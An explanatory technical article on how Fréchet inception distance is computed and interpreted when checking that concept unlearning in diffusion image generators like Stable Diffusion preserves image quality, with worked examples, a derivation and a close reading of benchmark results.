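# Fréchet inception distance as a check that concept unlearning preserves image quality and diversity

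## What is concept unlearning, and why must image quality be checked afterwards?

Concept unlearning changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen target concept, such as a painter's style, a cartoon character, a real person's face or nudity. Researchers also call it concept erasure or concept ablation. The generator is called the original model before the change and the edited model after it. Most edits change weights that the generator also uses for unrelated images, so unlearning can make those images worse. Researchers most often check for this damage with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a single number that measures how much two large sets of images differ.

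### From a prompt to an image

Most of this work concerns Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image generator that follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise mixed into its training pictures. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the model to predict the noise in it, removes some of the predicted noise, and repeats until a picture is left.

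Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, does this in 30 steps for the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". It also sets a seed of 32. The seed is an integer that fixes the starting noise, so changing it produces a different otter. Because the same seed and settings reproduce the same image, researchers can compare an original and an edited model picture by picture.

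An autoencoder first compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent"). The denoising network works on that grid instead of on pixels, and a decoder turns the final grid into a picture. Rombach and colleagues did this to save computation, since the strongest pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train.

A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into vectors. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers multiply each text vector by one matrix to get a "key" and by another to get a "value". The network compares the keys with the half-finished image and mixes in the values where the match is strong, so the word "otter" mainly affects the region that is turning into an otter. Several unlearning methods edit only these two matrices.

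At each step the network in fact predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$. This is classifier-free guidance, which pushes the picture towards the prompt. The notebook uses $\alpha = 7.5$.

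### Why edit a trained model

Developers train text-to-image generators on enormous collections of images scraped from the internet, which include copyrighted art, personal photographs and pornography. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) argues that every creator should be able to opt out at any time, for any image. The easiest response is to filter the output, but this doesn't help much once the code and weights are public, because anyone can switch the filter off.

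The thorough way to remove a concept is to delete the offending images and retrain the model. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, object that filtering billions of images is hard and that each new request would mean starting over. In one well-known large-scale attempt, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 trained it on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested it on the 4,703 prompts of a benchmark for inappropriate content. A nudity detector flagged 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4. Users also reported that the filtering may have hurt image quality.

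An edit takes minutes. Six methods come up again and again in the literature:

- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) steers the model away from the concept. Gandikota and colleagues train the edited model so that its prediction for the target's name matches $\epsilon(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)]$, computed by a frozen copy of the original, which is the guidance formula with its sign reversed.
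- Concept Ablation maps the target to a broader replacement. Kumari and colleagues train the model to treat "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as it would treat "a cute little cat".
- UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve a least-squares problem for new key and value matrices that send the target's text vector to a substitute's output while holding a list of other concepts in place, and the exact solution takes under a minute.
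- Selective Amnesia borrows from continual learning, the study of how networks can take on new tasks without losing old ones. Heng and Soh retrain the target prompt on substitute images, penalise changes to the weights on which the original model's output most depends, and keep replaying the original model's own images of other concepts.
- SalUn restricts the edit to selected weights. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, use gradients to find the weights that matter most for the target and update only those.
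- SPM leaves the original weights as they are. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, insert small add-on adapters, two vectors per layer, that learn to suppress the target and add about 0.05 percent to the model's size.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also covers methods that intervene only during image generation, without changing the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without these interventions. The 2023 methods ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE are still in use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses all three as baselines, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) includes a version of ESD for flow-matching models, a newer family of generators.

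### Forgetting and retention

According to Fan and colleagues, unlearning should stop the model from generating the unwanted content without making its normal images worse. Each of these two aims, forgetting and retention, is trivial to achieve alone.

Eval-Learn's *Concepts*, the guide to an open-source benchmarking library, advises users to read erasure and retention scores together, because a model can score perfectly on one and fail on the other. A model that returns a blank white square for every prompt has erased Snoopy perfectly but is useless. The original, unedited model has perfect retention, since every unrelated picture comes out exactly as before, but it still draws Snoopy on request.

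Unlearning methods can damage the rest of the model or fail to remove the concept. Fan and colleagues tried to remove airplanes from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Reversing the training on airplanes, or training on them with random labels, ruined the other classes. Further training on the remaining nine classes did not remove the airplanes.

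Changing one concept can affect others because concepts share weights. The matrices that process "Snoopy" also process "dog" and "kitchen". In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues note that with an earlier editing method, making the model draw doctors as women may also make it draw teachers as women. The ESD paper reports that training the layers outside cross-attention to remove Van Gogh's style also strips parts of that style from the work of other artists. Lyu and colleagues call this problem concept erosion and find that it gets worse as more concepts are removed. An edit that works well on its target can therefore still damage other concepts, so those must be checked too.

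### Prompts, detectors and CLIP score

Target prompts ask for the concept the model was meant to unlearn. The simplest are of the form "a photo of Snoopy". Users rarely write so plainly, so *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses about 10,000 varied prompts for each target, written by a language model. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) adds prompts that describe the target without naming it, such as one for a dog that begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail".

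Other prompts ask for a neighbouring concept, one that is similar to the target but should survive unlearning, such as Mickey Mouse when Snoopy is removed, or other cat breeds when Grumpy Cat is removed. Moon and colleagues choose the 100 dictionary words that score closest to the target in CLIP (described below), while Wei and colleagues ask ChatGPT to name the five most similar concepts in the same domain. These procedures could produce quite different lists, so an unlearning method that scores well on "similar concepts" in one paper may not score well in another.

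Prompts unrelated to the target concept are usually captions from COCO, a large dataset of everyday photographs with written descriptions. Moon and colleagues use 30,000 of these captions.

Researchers mostly use a concept detector to decide whether an image contains a concept. The detector is either a classifier or a vision-language model (a model that takes in images and text together). The GIPHY celebrity detector, for example, recognises famous faces with a reported accuracy of 98 percent, and other detectors look for nudity or offensive content. No such classifier exists for most cartoon characters, so Moon and colleagues give a vision-language model three example images and have it reason step by step about a fourth. On labelled images, their default detector was right 83.2 percent of the time for Disney characters and 82.5 percent for art styles. It was therefore wrong on about one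 image in six, which is a large error rate when comparing two methods that differ by a few points.

Detector scores also need a baseline. In tests by Wei and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 92.5 out of 100 for "erasing" celebrities when the prompts were long descriptions without names, because the model can't draw a particular actor from a description. Papers also differ in whether a higher or lower score is better. Kim and Qi define the erasure success rate as the share of images that still contain the target, so lower is better, whereas Wei and colleagues count the images without it.

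Detectors deal with one concept at a time, so researchers use the CLIP score as a general check that images still follow their prompts. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's, averaged over many pairs. *CLIPScore* (2021) introduced it for grading image captions and multiplied the similarity by 2.5 (*Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, 2025). Unlearning papers often seem to report the similarity times 100 instead. For instance, the UCE paper reports 31.32 for the original Stable Diffusion on COCO captions.

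The CLIP score can check both demands. Kumari and colleagues want it to be low between the edited model's images and the words "Grumpy Cat", and high between its images and the names of other breeds. But it measures only how well an image matches a text. A smeared, plasticky image of a bus on a street may still match "a bus on a street" quite well, and a model that draws nearly the same bus every time need not score lower. A second measure that compares whole sets of images, including how they look and how much they vary, is therefore useful.

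### The retrained model as a standard

In principle, the ideal standard for such a comparison is a model retrained from scratch on the training data with every image of the target concept removed. Fan and colleagues call retraining the gold standard of unlearning. The retrained model would show both what a model should generate when prompted for a concept absent from its training data and how good its other images can be without the removed images. On CIFAR-10, where retraining was feasible, they trained a model without airplanes. It generated unrelated images when prompted for an airplane, and its images of cars, birds and horses stayed intact.

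Retraining a generator the size of Stable Diffusion is too expensive in nearly every case, because each target would need its own retrained model. Gandikota and colleagues also point out in the ESD paper that nudity or an artist's style may come from a large and unknown part of the training data, so nobody can list the images to delete. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, add that retraining on curated data is often ineffective because models combine what they have learned. A model trained on images of skin, bodies and classical statues may be able to produce a nude without training on explicit photographs. In practice, researchers compare the edited model's images with real photographs, or with the original model's images for the same prompts.

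### How often papers report FID

Wei and colleagues compare how 19 earlier papers evaluated unlearning. Eight of the nine papers that propose a method measure image quality, as do six of the ten benchmark papers, but none of the nine method papers tests concepts similar to the target. These counts include quality measures other than FID, so they probably overstate its use somewhat. For example, they include Kumari and colleagues, who report the closely related kernel Inception distance instead.

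FID is still used across the field. Heng and Soh compute it on the classes their model should remember, the UCE paper reports it on COCO captions, and Kim and Qi describe it as "widely used" for tracking changes in image quality. Newer benchmarks also use it. Moon and colleagues compute it twice, against real photographs and against the original model's output. Mansi and colleagues include it among the nine metrics their library applies to twelve unlearning techniques. *EMMA* uses it as the only measure of image quality.

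## How is FID calculated?

FID reduces each of two sets of images to a mean and a covariance matrix, then measures the gap between these summaries. One set comes from the edited model. The other is the reference set, which may hold real photographs or the original model's images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the measure, and Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, lay out the procedure step by step:

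1. Generate a large number of images with the edited model. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000.
2. Resize every image in both sets to 299 × 299 pixels, the input size of the Inception-v3 classifier.
3. Run each image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before its final decision. These are the image's Inception features.
4. For each set, compute the mean of the features and their covariance matrix.
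5. Put the two means and the two covariance matrices into the formula below.

The FID calculation does not use the prompts. If a test had equal numbers of bus and kitchen prompts, a model that drew kitchens for the bus prompts and buses for the kitchen prompts could score as well as one that matched every prompt.

### Features, means and covariances

Inception-v3 was trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which include many breeds of dog and kinds of vehicle. *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network computes the features used in FID. Each of 2,048 filters produces a response at 64 positions in the image. The network sets negative responses to zero, then averages over the 64 positions to get one feature per filter. A feature is therefore never negative, and it roughly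 measures how strongly a visual pattern is present, regardless of where it appears.

Comparing features makes more sense than comparing pixels. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, but the picture still shows the same scene. Parmar and colleagues note that features from deep networks match human judgments of similarity well.

The mean of a set is a list of 2,048 averages, one per feature. The covariance matrix is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, which is the average squared deviation from that feature's mean. Every other entry shows whether two features tend to rise and fall together across the images. Since the table is symmetric, it holds about 2.1 million distinct numbers. Estimating so many from a limited number of images is one reason the score depends on sample size.

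With $m_1$ and $C_1$ for the mean and covariance matrix of the reference set, and $m_2$ and $C_2$ for those of the edited model's images, the formula is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first part, the mean term, is the sum of the squared differences between the two means across all 2,048 features. The second part is the covariance term, where $\mathrm{Tr}$ stands for the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, so $\mathrm{Tr}(C_1)$ is the total variance of the reference set. The power of one half means a matrix square root, a matrix that gives $C_1 C_2$ when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are equal, this square root is $C_1$, and the covariance term is $\mathrm{Tr}(2C_1 - 2C_1) = 0$.

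The score has a minimum of 0 and no maximum. *FID*, a page in the guide to the eval-learn benchmarking library, gives a range of 10 to 30 for unmodified Stable Diffusion measured against real COCO photographs.

### Worked examples with one and two features

The formula is easier to follow if Inception-v3 computes only one feature. Each covariance matrix then shrinks to a single variance, $s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation, and the formula becomes

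$$\mathrm{FID} = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 s_1 s_2 = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$$

Suppose the reference images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the edited model's images have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The mean term is $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so the FID is 0.29.

Now suppose the edit leaves the mean at 0 but halves the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5. The edited model's images vary less in this feature, and this loss of variety gives a score of $(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.25$. If the model produced the same image every time, the standard deviation would be 0 and the score would be 1. These standard deviations are calculated over the images from all prompts together, so they can hide a loss of variety within a single prompt.

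A score of 0.25 doesn't show how the distribution changed, though. Widening the spread from 1 to 1.5 gives the same score, and so does moving the mean by 0.5 with the spread unchanged.

When the features are uncorrelated, FID is the sum of the one-feature scores, so small differences can add up. If the mean of each of the 2,048 features moves by 0.05, the mean term is $2{,}048 \times 0.0025 = 5.12$.

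Correlations matter too. Take two features that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both sets. In the reference set they are unrelated, while in the edited model's images they have a correlation of 0.8. If one feature responded to snow and the other to trees, this could mean that the edited model had started to draw snow mostly in forests. Each feature on its own looks unchanged, but the formula gives

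$$(\sqrt{1.8} - 1)^2 + (\sqrt{0.2} - 1)^2 \approx 0.42$$

The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal in which both features rise together and 0.2 along the diagonal in which one feature rises as the other falls. In the reference set, both variances are 1.

FID is a squared distance, so doubling the shift in the mean multiplies the mean term by four. Scores also don't add up across successive shifts. For example, if three sets have means 0, 1 and 2 and equal spreads, neighbouring sets have an FID of 1, but the first and last have an FID of 4.

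### Why the formula gives a Wasserstein distance

Imagine two sets with the same number of images. Pair every image in one set with an image in the other, and compute the average squared distance between the feature vectors in each pair. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average that any pairing can achieve. For probability distributions,

$$W_2^2 = \min\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2$$

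where $X$ follows the first distribution, $Y$ follows the second, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs, and the minimum covers every possible way of pairing them. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the other name, Fréchet distance, to a 1957 paper in which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied this quantity for single numbers.

The mean term comes out first. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, give the short proof. Write $X = m_1 + U$ and $Y = m_2 + V$, so that $U$ and $V$ are deviations from the means and both average zero. Expanding the square gives

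$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|U - V\|^2 + 2\,(m_1 - m_2)\cdot\mathbb{E}[U - V]$$

The last part is zero because $U$ and $V$ average zero. The first part is the same for every pairing. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|U - V\|^2 = \mathrm{Tr}(C_1) + \mathrm{Tr}(C_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}[U \cdot V]$$

The total variances are also fixed, so the best pairing maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U \cdot V]$. It pairs images that deviate from their means in similar ways.

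With one feature, $\mathbb{E}[UV]$ equals $r s_1 s_2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the paired values. The largest possible correlation is 1, which two normal distributions can reach if we pair values that lie the same number of standard deviations from their own means. The remainder is then $s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 s_1 s_2$, or $(s_1 - s_2)^2$, as in the worked examples.

With many features, the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[U \cdot V]$ is $\mathrm{Tr}\left((C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\right)$. Hamm and Korzeniowski credit this bound to Dowson and Landau. Two normal distributions reach the bound because a suitable linear transformation turns one into the other. Substituting this value gives the FID formula.

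Many papers write the square root as $(C_1^{1/2} C_2 C_1^{1/2})^{1/2}$, which gives the same score. Hamm and Korzeniowski show that the two matrices under the outer square root have the same eigenvalues. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so the square roots also have the same trace.

FID is therefore the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two normal distributions with the given means and covariances. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) stresses that this differs from the distance between the original image distributions. Even for the features, the formula is exact only in special cases such as normal distributions. For other feature distributions, Wu explains, it gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. Sampling error aside, FID can therefore understate the distance between two sets of features but not overstate it.

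### The Inception score and the 2017 experiments

Heusel and colleagues were studying generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. A GAN trains one network to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Their paper is mostly about training the two networks at different speeds, and they needed a way to tell whether this produced better images.

The usual measure before FID was the Inception score, which *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) had proposed as a substitute for human raters. It uses the Inception classifier's final output, a probability for each of 1,000 classes. A good generator should produce images that the classifier labels with confidence, and the labels should vary from image to image. The score measures how much each image's probabilities differ, on average, from the mean probabilities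 for the whole set. It ranges from 1 to 1,000, and higher is better.

Heusel and colleagues objected that the Inception score does not compare generated images with real ones. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) later illustrated the problem using single numbers in place of images. The real data come in equal shares from two overlapping normal distributions, centred on −1 and +1. On an equivalent of the Inception score, a generator that spreads its values evenly between −100 and 100 scores higher than the real data, because most of its values are far enough from zero for a classifier to assign them confidently to one of the two distributions. With the real data as the reference set, FID would be 0 for the real distribution and more than 3,000 for the even spread.

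Using a reference set also makes FID usable as a check on unlearning. The Inception score doesn't use one, so an edited model could replace every street photograph with a sharp picture of an animal and still score well, as long as the animals varied.

Two distributions are equal only if a very large family of functions has the same averages under both. Heusel and colleagues used only the averages that give the mean and covariance, "for practical reasons". They treated the features as normally distributed because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it adds the fewest further assumptions.

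To test the measure, they took CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, and damaged the pictures on purpose. They computed the reference mean and covariance from all the CelebA images and compared them with 50,000 randomly selected ones, using three increasing levels of each kind of damage:

| Disturbance | Levels |
|---|---|
| Random noise mixed into the image | 25, 50 and 75 percent noise |
| Gaussian blur | Blur width (standard deviation) of 1, 2 and 4 |
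| Five black rectangles at random places | Size set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the image size |
| A swirl around the centre | Strength 1, 2 and 4 |
| Pixels switched to black or white | 10, 20 and 30 percent of pixels |
| Faces replaced by ImageNet pictures | 25, 50 and 75 percent of images |

FID rose at every step for all six disturbances. Heusel and colleagues converted the Inception score into a distance that should also have risen, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell.

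This is good evidence that FID responds to both blurry pictures and pictures of the wrong thing. But the damage was heavy, since five of the six disturbances affected every image and the last replaced at least a quarter of the set. The experiment did not test whether FID detects a change that ruins only a few pictures and leaves most almost untouched, as an unlearning edit may do. Heusel and colleagues also describe FID as consistent with human judgment, but they used no human raters in the experiment and assumed that more noise or blur looks worse.

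### Different sets can have an FID of 0

An FID of 0 means that the features of the two sets have the same mean and covariance, but the images may still be different. In the one-feature case, for example, the reference values could follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and most values near 0. In the other set, half of the images could have the value −1 and the other half +1. Their mean is also 0, and every value lies exactly 1 away from it, so the variance is also 1 and the FID is 0.

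The FID here is 0, but the true squared Wasserstein distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40. This is the average squared distance under the best pairing, which matches every negative value with −1 and every positive value with +1.

Luzi and colleagues draw five one-dimensional distributions with the same mean and variance: one normal, one flat, one sharply peaked and two with two humps each. The FID between any two of them is 0, even though their shapes are very different. *FLD+* (2024) gives a multidimensional example, in which the FID is 0 between a mixture of four normal distributions and a single normal distribution with the same overall mean and covariance.

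A mean and a covariance matrix would describe Inception features completely if the features followed a normal distribution. Luzi and colleagues tested each of the 2,048 features separately for normality on the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, and all of them failed. With so many images, a statistical test can reject normality because of even a slight departure, but the departure here doesn't look slight. The histogram they show for a randomly chosen feature has a spike near zero and nothing below it, as one would expect from averages of responses that can't be negative.

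An unlearning edit that changes the images is unlikely to produce an FID of exactly 0, because it would have to preserve 2,048 means and about 2.1 million variances and covariances. But FID still does not detect any part of the change that leaves these statistics the same, such as a smooth range of images splitting into separate clusters.

### How little a small share of damaged images moves the score

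Suppose that an edited model reproduces the reference images perfectly, except for a randomly chosen share $p$. In those images the features all move by the same vector $d$. The mean of the whole set then moves by only $p\,d$, because the unchanged images dilute the shift. The mean term is

$$\|p\,d\|^2 = p^2\,\|d\|^2$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $\|d\|^2 = 100$, the mean term is $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$. If the same damage affected every image instead of one in a hundred, the mean term would be 100, which is 10,000 times as large.

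The damaged images also change the spread. If the reference images have standard deviation $s$ in the direction of $d$, and their variation in that direction is uncorrelated with the rest, the variance there rises from $s^2$ to $s^2 + p(1-p)\|d\|^2$. The one-feature formula then gives a covariance term of

$$\left(\sqrt{s^2 + p(1-p)\|d\|^2} - s\right)^2 \approx \frac{p^2\,\|d\|^4}{4s^2}$$

The approximation holds when $p$ is small enough that the added variance is small compared with $s^2$. This term also shrinks with $p^2$. With $\|d\|^2 = 100$ and $s = 5$, the exact formulas give these scores:

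| Share of images damaged | Mean term | Covariance term | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 2.61 | 8.86 |
| 50% | 25.00 | 4.29 | 29.29 |
| 100% | 100.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |

The covariance term returns to 0 in the last row because moving every image by the same vector doesn't change their spread. Contaminating 25 percent of the images, the lowest level Heusel and colleagues tried, gives a score about 450 times as high as contaminating 1 percent.

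The result depends on how much the reference images already vary in the direction of the damage. With $s = 1$ instead of 5, damage to 1 percent of the images gives a covariance term of 0.17. If the reference images didn't vary in that direction at all, the term would be 0.99 and would shrink only in proportion to $p$. FID is thus more sensitive to a few pictures with a strange new artefact than to a few that show the wrong ordinary object, such as a cat instead of a dog, because everyday photographs already vary in that direction.

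Real damage would shift the features of different images by different vectors. But changing a small share of the images still changes the mean and covariance matrix roughly in proportion to that share, and FID grows roughly with the square of these changes in feature directions where the reference images already vary.

All of this assumes that the two sets match apart from the damage. When the reference set consists of real photographs, the original model's images already differ from it. If $a$ is the gap between the means before the damage, the mean term becomes

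$$\|a + p\,d\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + 2p\,(a \cdot d) + p^2\,\|d\|^2$$

The middle part is proportional to $p$, so it can be much larger than the last part, and it can be positive or negative. With a gap of length 1 and a shift of length 10 in 1 percent of the images, the mean term rises from 1 to 1.21 if the shift points away from the real photographs and falls to 0.81 if it points towards them. In the second case, the damage can improve the score.

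## Which two sets of images are compared?

The meaning of an FID score therefore depends on the reference set. Unlearning papers make at least four different comparisons, and often report the result of each simply as "FID":

| Comparison | Prompts for the edited model | Reference set | What a score of 0 would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-image FID | Unrelated prompts, usually COCO captions | Real COCO photographs | The edited model's images match the photographs |
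| Original-model FID | Usually unrelated prompts | The original model's images for the same prompts | The edit left the output unchanged |
| FID on the remaining classes | Every class except the target | Real images of those classes | The edited model's images match the real images of the classes it should keep |
| Retrained-model FID | Any prompts, including target prompts | Images from a model trained without the target concept | The edit had the same effect as retraining |

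In every row, "match" and "unchanged" refer only to the means and covariances of the Inception features.

### What each comparison can answer

Real-image FID measures how closely the edited model's images resemble photographs. Even the original model doesn't score near 0, so the edited model's score is informative only when compared with the original's. A score of 14 would suggest little damage if the original model scored 13, and an improvement in realism if the original scored 20.

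The captions also need to exclude the target concept. This is easy for Snoopy or Taylor Swift, but COCO has many photographs of cats, bananas and airplanes. If the target is cats, some captions mention cats and some reference photographs show them, so successful forgetting can itself raise the score.

Original-model FID measures how much the edit changed the output. It needs no photographs, so researchers can also use it for cartoons or oil paintings. But it treats the original model's output as the ideal, so an edit that fixed badly drawn hands could raise the score, just as one that made them worse could.

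FID on the remaining classes suits small generators trained on labelled images. For a CIFAR-10 model that has unlearned airplanes, for example, FID would compare real images of the other nine classes with the edited model's images of those same classes. Heng and Soh compute FID this way, on the classes to be remembered. The score measures how well the model still reproduces the rest of its training data.

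Leaving the airplanes in the reference set would penalise a model for forgetting them. In the earlier example of partial damage, the FID was 1.69 when 10 percent of the images differed from the rest by a squared distance of 100. Swapping the two sets does not change the FID, so under the same assumptions, a model that had forgotten airplanes and drew everything else perfectly would also score 1.69 against a reference set with 10 percent airplanes.

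Of the four, only retrained-model FID can sensibly include target prompts, because the other reference images for those prompts would show the target. Moon and colleagues consider FID unsuitable for judging the quality of images generated from target prompts, so they give each of those images an aesthetic score instead.

Retraining Stable Diffusion from scratch costs so much that George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, train the existing model further instead. They use the dataset from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, which contains pictures in many artistic styles. They first train Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the whole dataset, and unlearning starts from this model. For each of three target styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet), they then train a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same dataset without that style.

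The copy has still been exposed to Van Gogh's work, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 could already imitate the painter before the extra training. It lacks the UnlearnCanvas version of the style, which George and colleagues note looks quite different from the historical paintings.

They compare the two models with a measure called FADE instead of FID. If $p_r(x)$ is the probability that the reference model draws image $x$ for a given prompt and $p_e(x)$ is the edited model's probability, then

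$$\mathrm{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log \frac{p_r(x)}{p_e(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_e}\left[\log \frac{p_e(x)}{p_r(x)}\right]$$

Each part takes images from one model and measures how much less likely the other model is to generate them. FADE is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, a much stricter condition than an FID of 0. Diffusion models don't provide these probabilities directly, so researchers estimate FADE from how well each model removes noise from the images.

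### Two scores for the same edited models

Moon and colleagues report both real-image FID and original-model FID in their Holistic Unlearning Benchmark (HUB), which shows how far the two can differ. They test seven unlearning methods, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the original model, on 33 target concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten cartoon and game characters, and three kinds of unsafe content (nudity, violence and disturbing images).

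Four of the methods are ESD, Concept Ablation, UCE and Selective Amnesia. The others are:

- SLD (Safe Latent Diffusion), which steers each image away from the target during generation and leaves the weights alone.
- Receler, which trains a small adapter with the same objective as ESD, plus a mask that is meant to confine the change to the target.
- MACE, which locates the parts of an image that respond to the target's name and uses them to guide the training of small add-on weights.

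Each resulting model draws images for 30,000 COCO captions. Moon and colleagues compare these with real COCO images to get real-image FID, and with the original model's images to get what they call FID-SD. One of their tables sets the two averages side by side. Their main results table instead gives an "overall" real-image FID, which differs:

| Method | Real-image FID (side-by-side table) | Original-model FID (side-by-side table) | Real-image FID (main results table) |
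|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.203 | 0.000 | 13.203 |
| MACE | 13.313 | 4.561 | 15.303 |
| Concept Ablation | 13.566 | 3.203 | 14.203 |
| UCE | 13.783 | 3.380 | 13.822 |
| ESD | 14.174 | 4.481 | 14.525 |
| Receler | 14.990 | 4.871 | 15.190 |
| SLD | 16.198 | 4.484 | 16.567 |
| Selective Amnesia | 26.530 | 21.574 | 32.572 |

The two averages of real-image FID differ because they weight the concepts differently. Each method has a single FID for all three kinds of unsafe content, apparently because one edited model covers them all. That FID has a weight of 1/31 in the side-by-side table, which averages 31 values, and 1/4 in the main table, which averages the four categories.

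The choice of average matters most for MACE, which scores 22.153 on unsafe content and about 13 on everything else. Its real-image FID is the best of the seven methods under one average and fifth best under the other. Moon and colleagues accordingly name MACE among the methods that preserve image quality well, but place it fifth in their image-quality ranking.

MACE also ranks fifth on original-model FID, and one model again has a large effect on its average. MACE's scores for the other 30 targets lie between 3.62 and 4.20, so the unsafe-content model must have scored about 24.6 to bring the average up to 4.561. HUB's detailed results list that model's original-model FID as 4.561 and its real-image FID as 13.313. These are exactly MACE's overall averages on the two measures, so they look like a copying error.

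Receler's averages may be too high as well. Its scores for SpongeBob and Stitch are almost identical to Selective Amnesia's (for SpongeBob, a real-image FID of 26.270 against 26.292), while its other character scores are all below 15. The calculation may have used images from the wrong model. Without these two targets, Receler's averages would be about 14.24 and 4.09, close to ESD's.

### How a model can change without moving away from the photographs

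In the side-by-side table, MACE's average real-image FID is only 0.11 above the original model's, which suggests almost no change, but its average original-model FID is 4.561. These results are compatible because the first score measures distance from real images and the second measures distance from the original model's images.

FID is a squared distance, so its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}$, is easier to reason about. Unlike FID, $d$ satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two points is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. In the earlier example with means of 0, 1 and 2, the FIDs of 1, 1 and 4 violate this inequality, but their square roots, 1, 1 and 2, satisfy it.

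The rule follows from how the Wasserstein distance pairs points. FID treats each set of images as a normal distribution, and $d$ is the root-mean-square distance between paired points under the pairing that makes it smallest. If we pair the photographs' distribution with the original model's in this way, and the original model's with the edited model's, the two pairings together link every photograph point to an edited-model point. The straight line between two linked points is never longer than the path through the original model's point. Similarly, the root-mean-square length of the direct links is at most the sum of the root-mean-square distances in the two pairings. The best direct pairing has a root-mean-square distance no greater than that of these links.

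With $P$ for the photographs, $O$ for the original model and $E$ for the edited model, the triangle inequality sets both a lower and an upper limit:

$$|d(P,O) - d(O,E)| \;\le\; d(P,E) \;\le\; d(P,O) + d(O,E)$$

For MACE, $d(P,O) = \sqrt{13.203} = 3.634$ and $d(O,E) = \sqrt{4.561} = 2.136$. The edited model's distance from the photographs could therefore be anywhere from 1.50 to 5.77, or a real-image FID of about 2.2 to 33.3. The actual distance is $\sqrt{13.313} = 3.649$, only 0.015 more than the original model's.

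Similarly, someone who lives 3.6 km from the town hall can walk to a house 2.1 km away and still be 3.6 km from the town hall.

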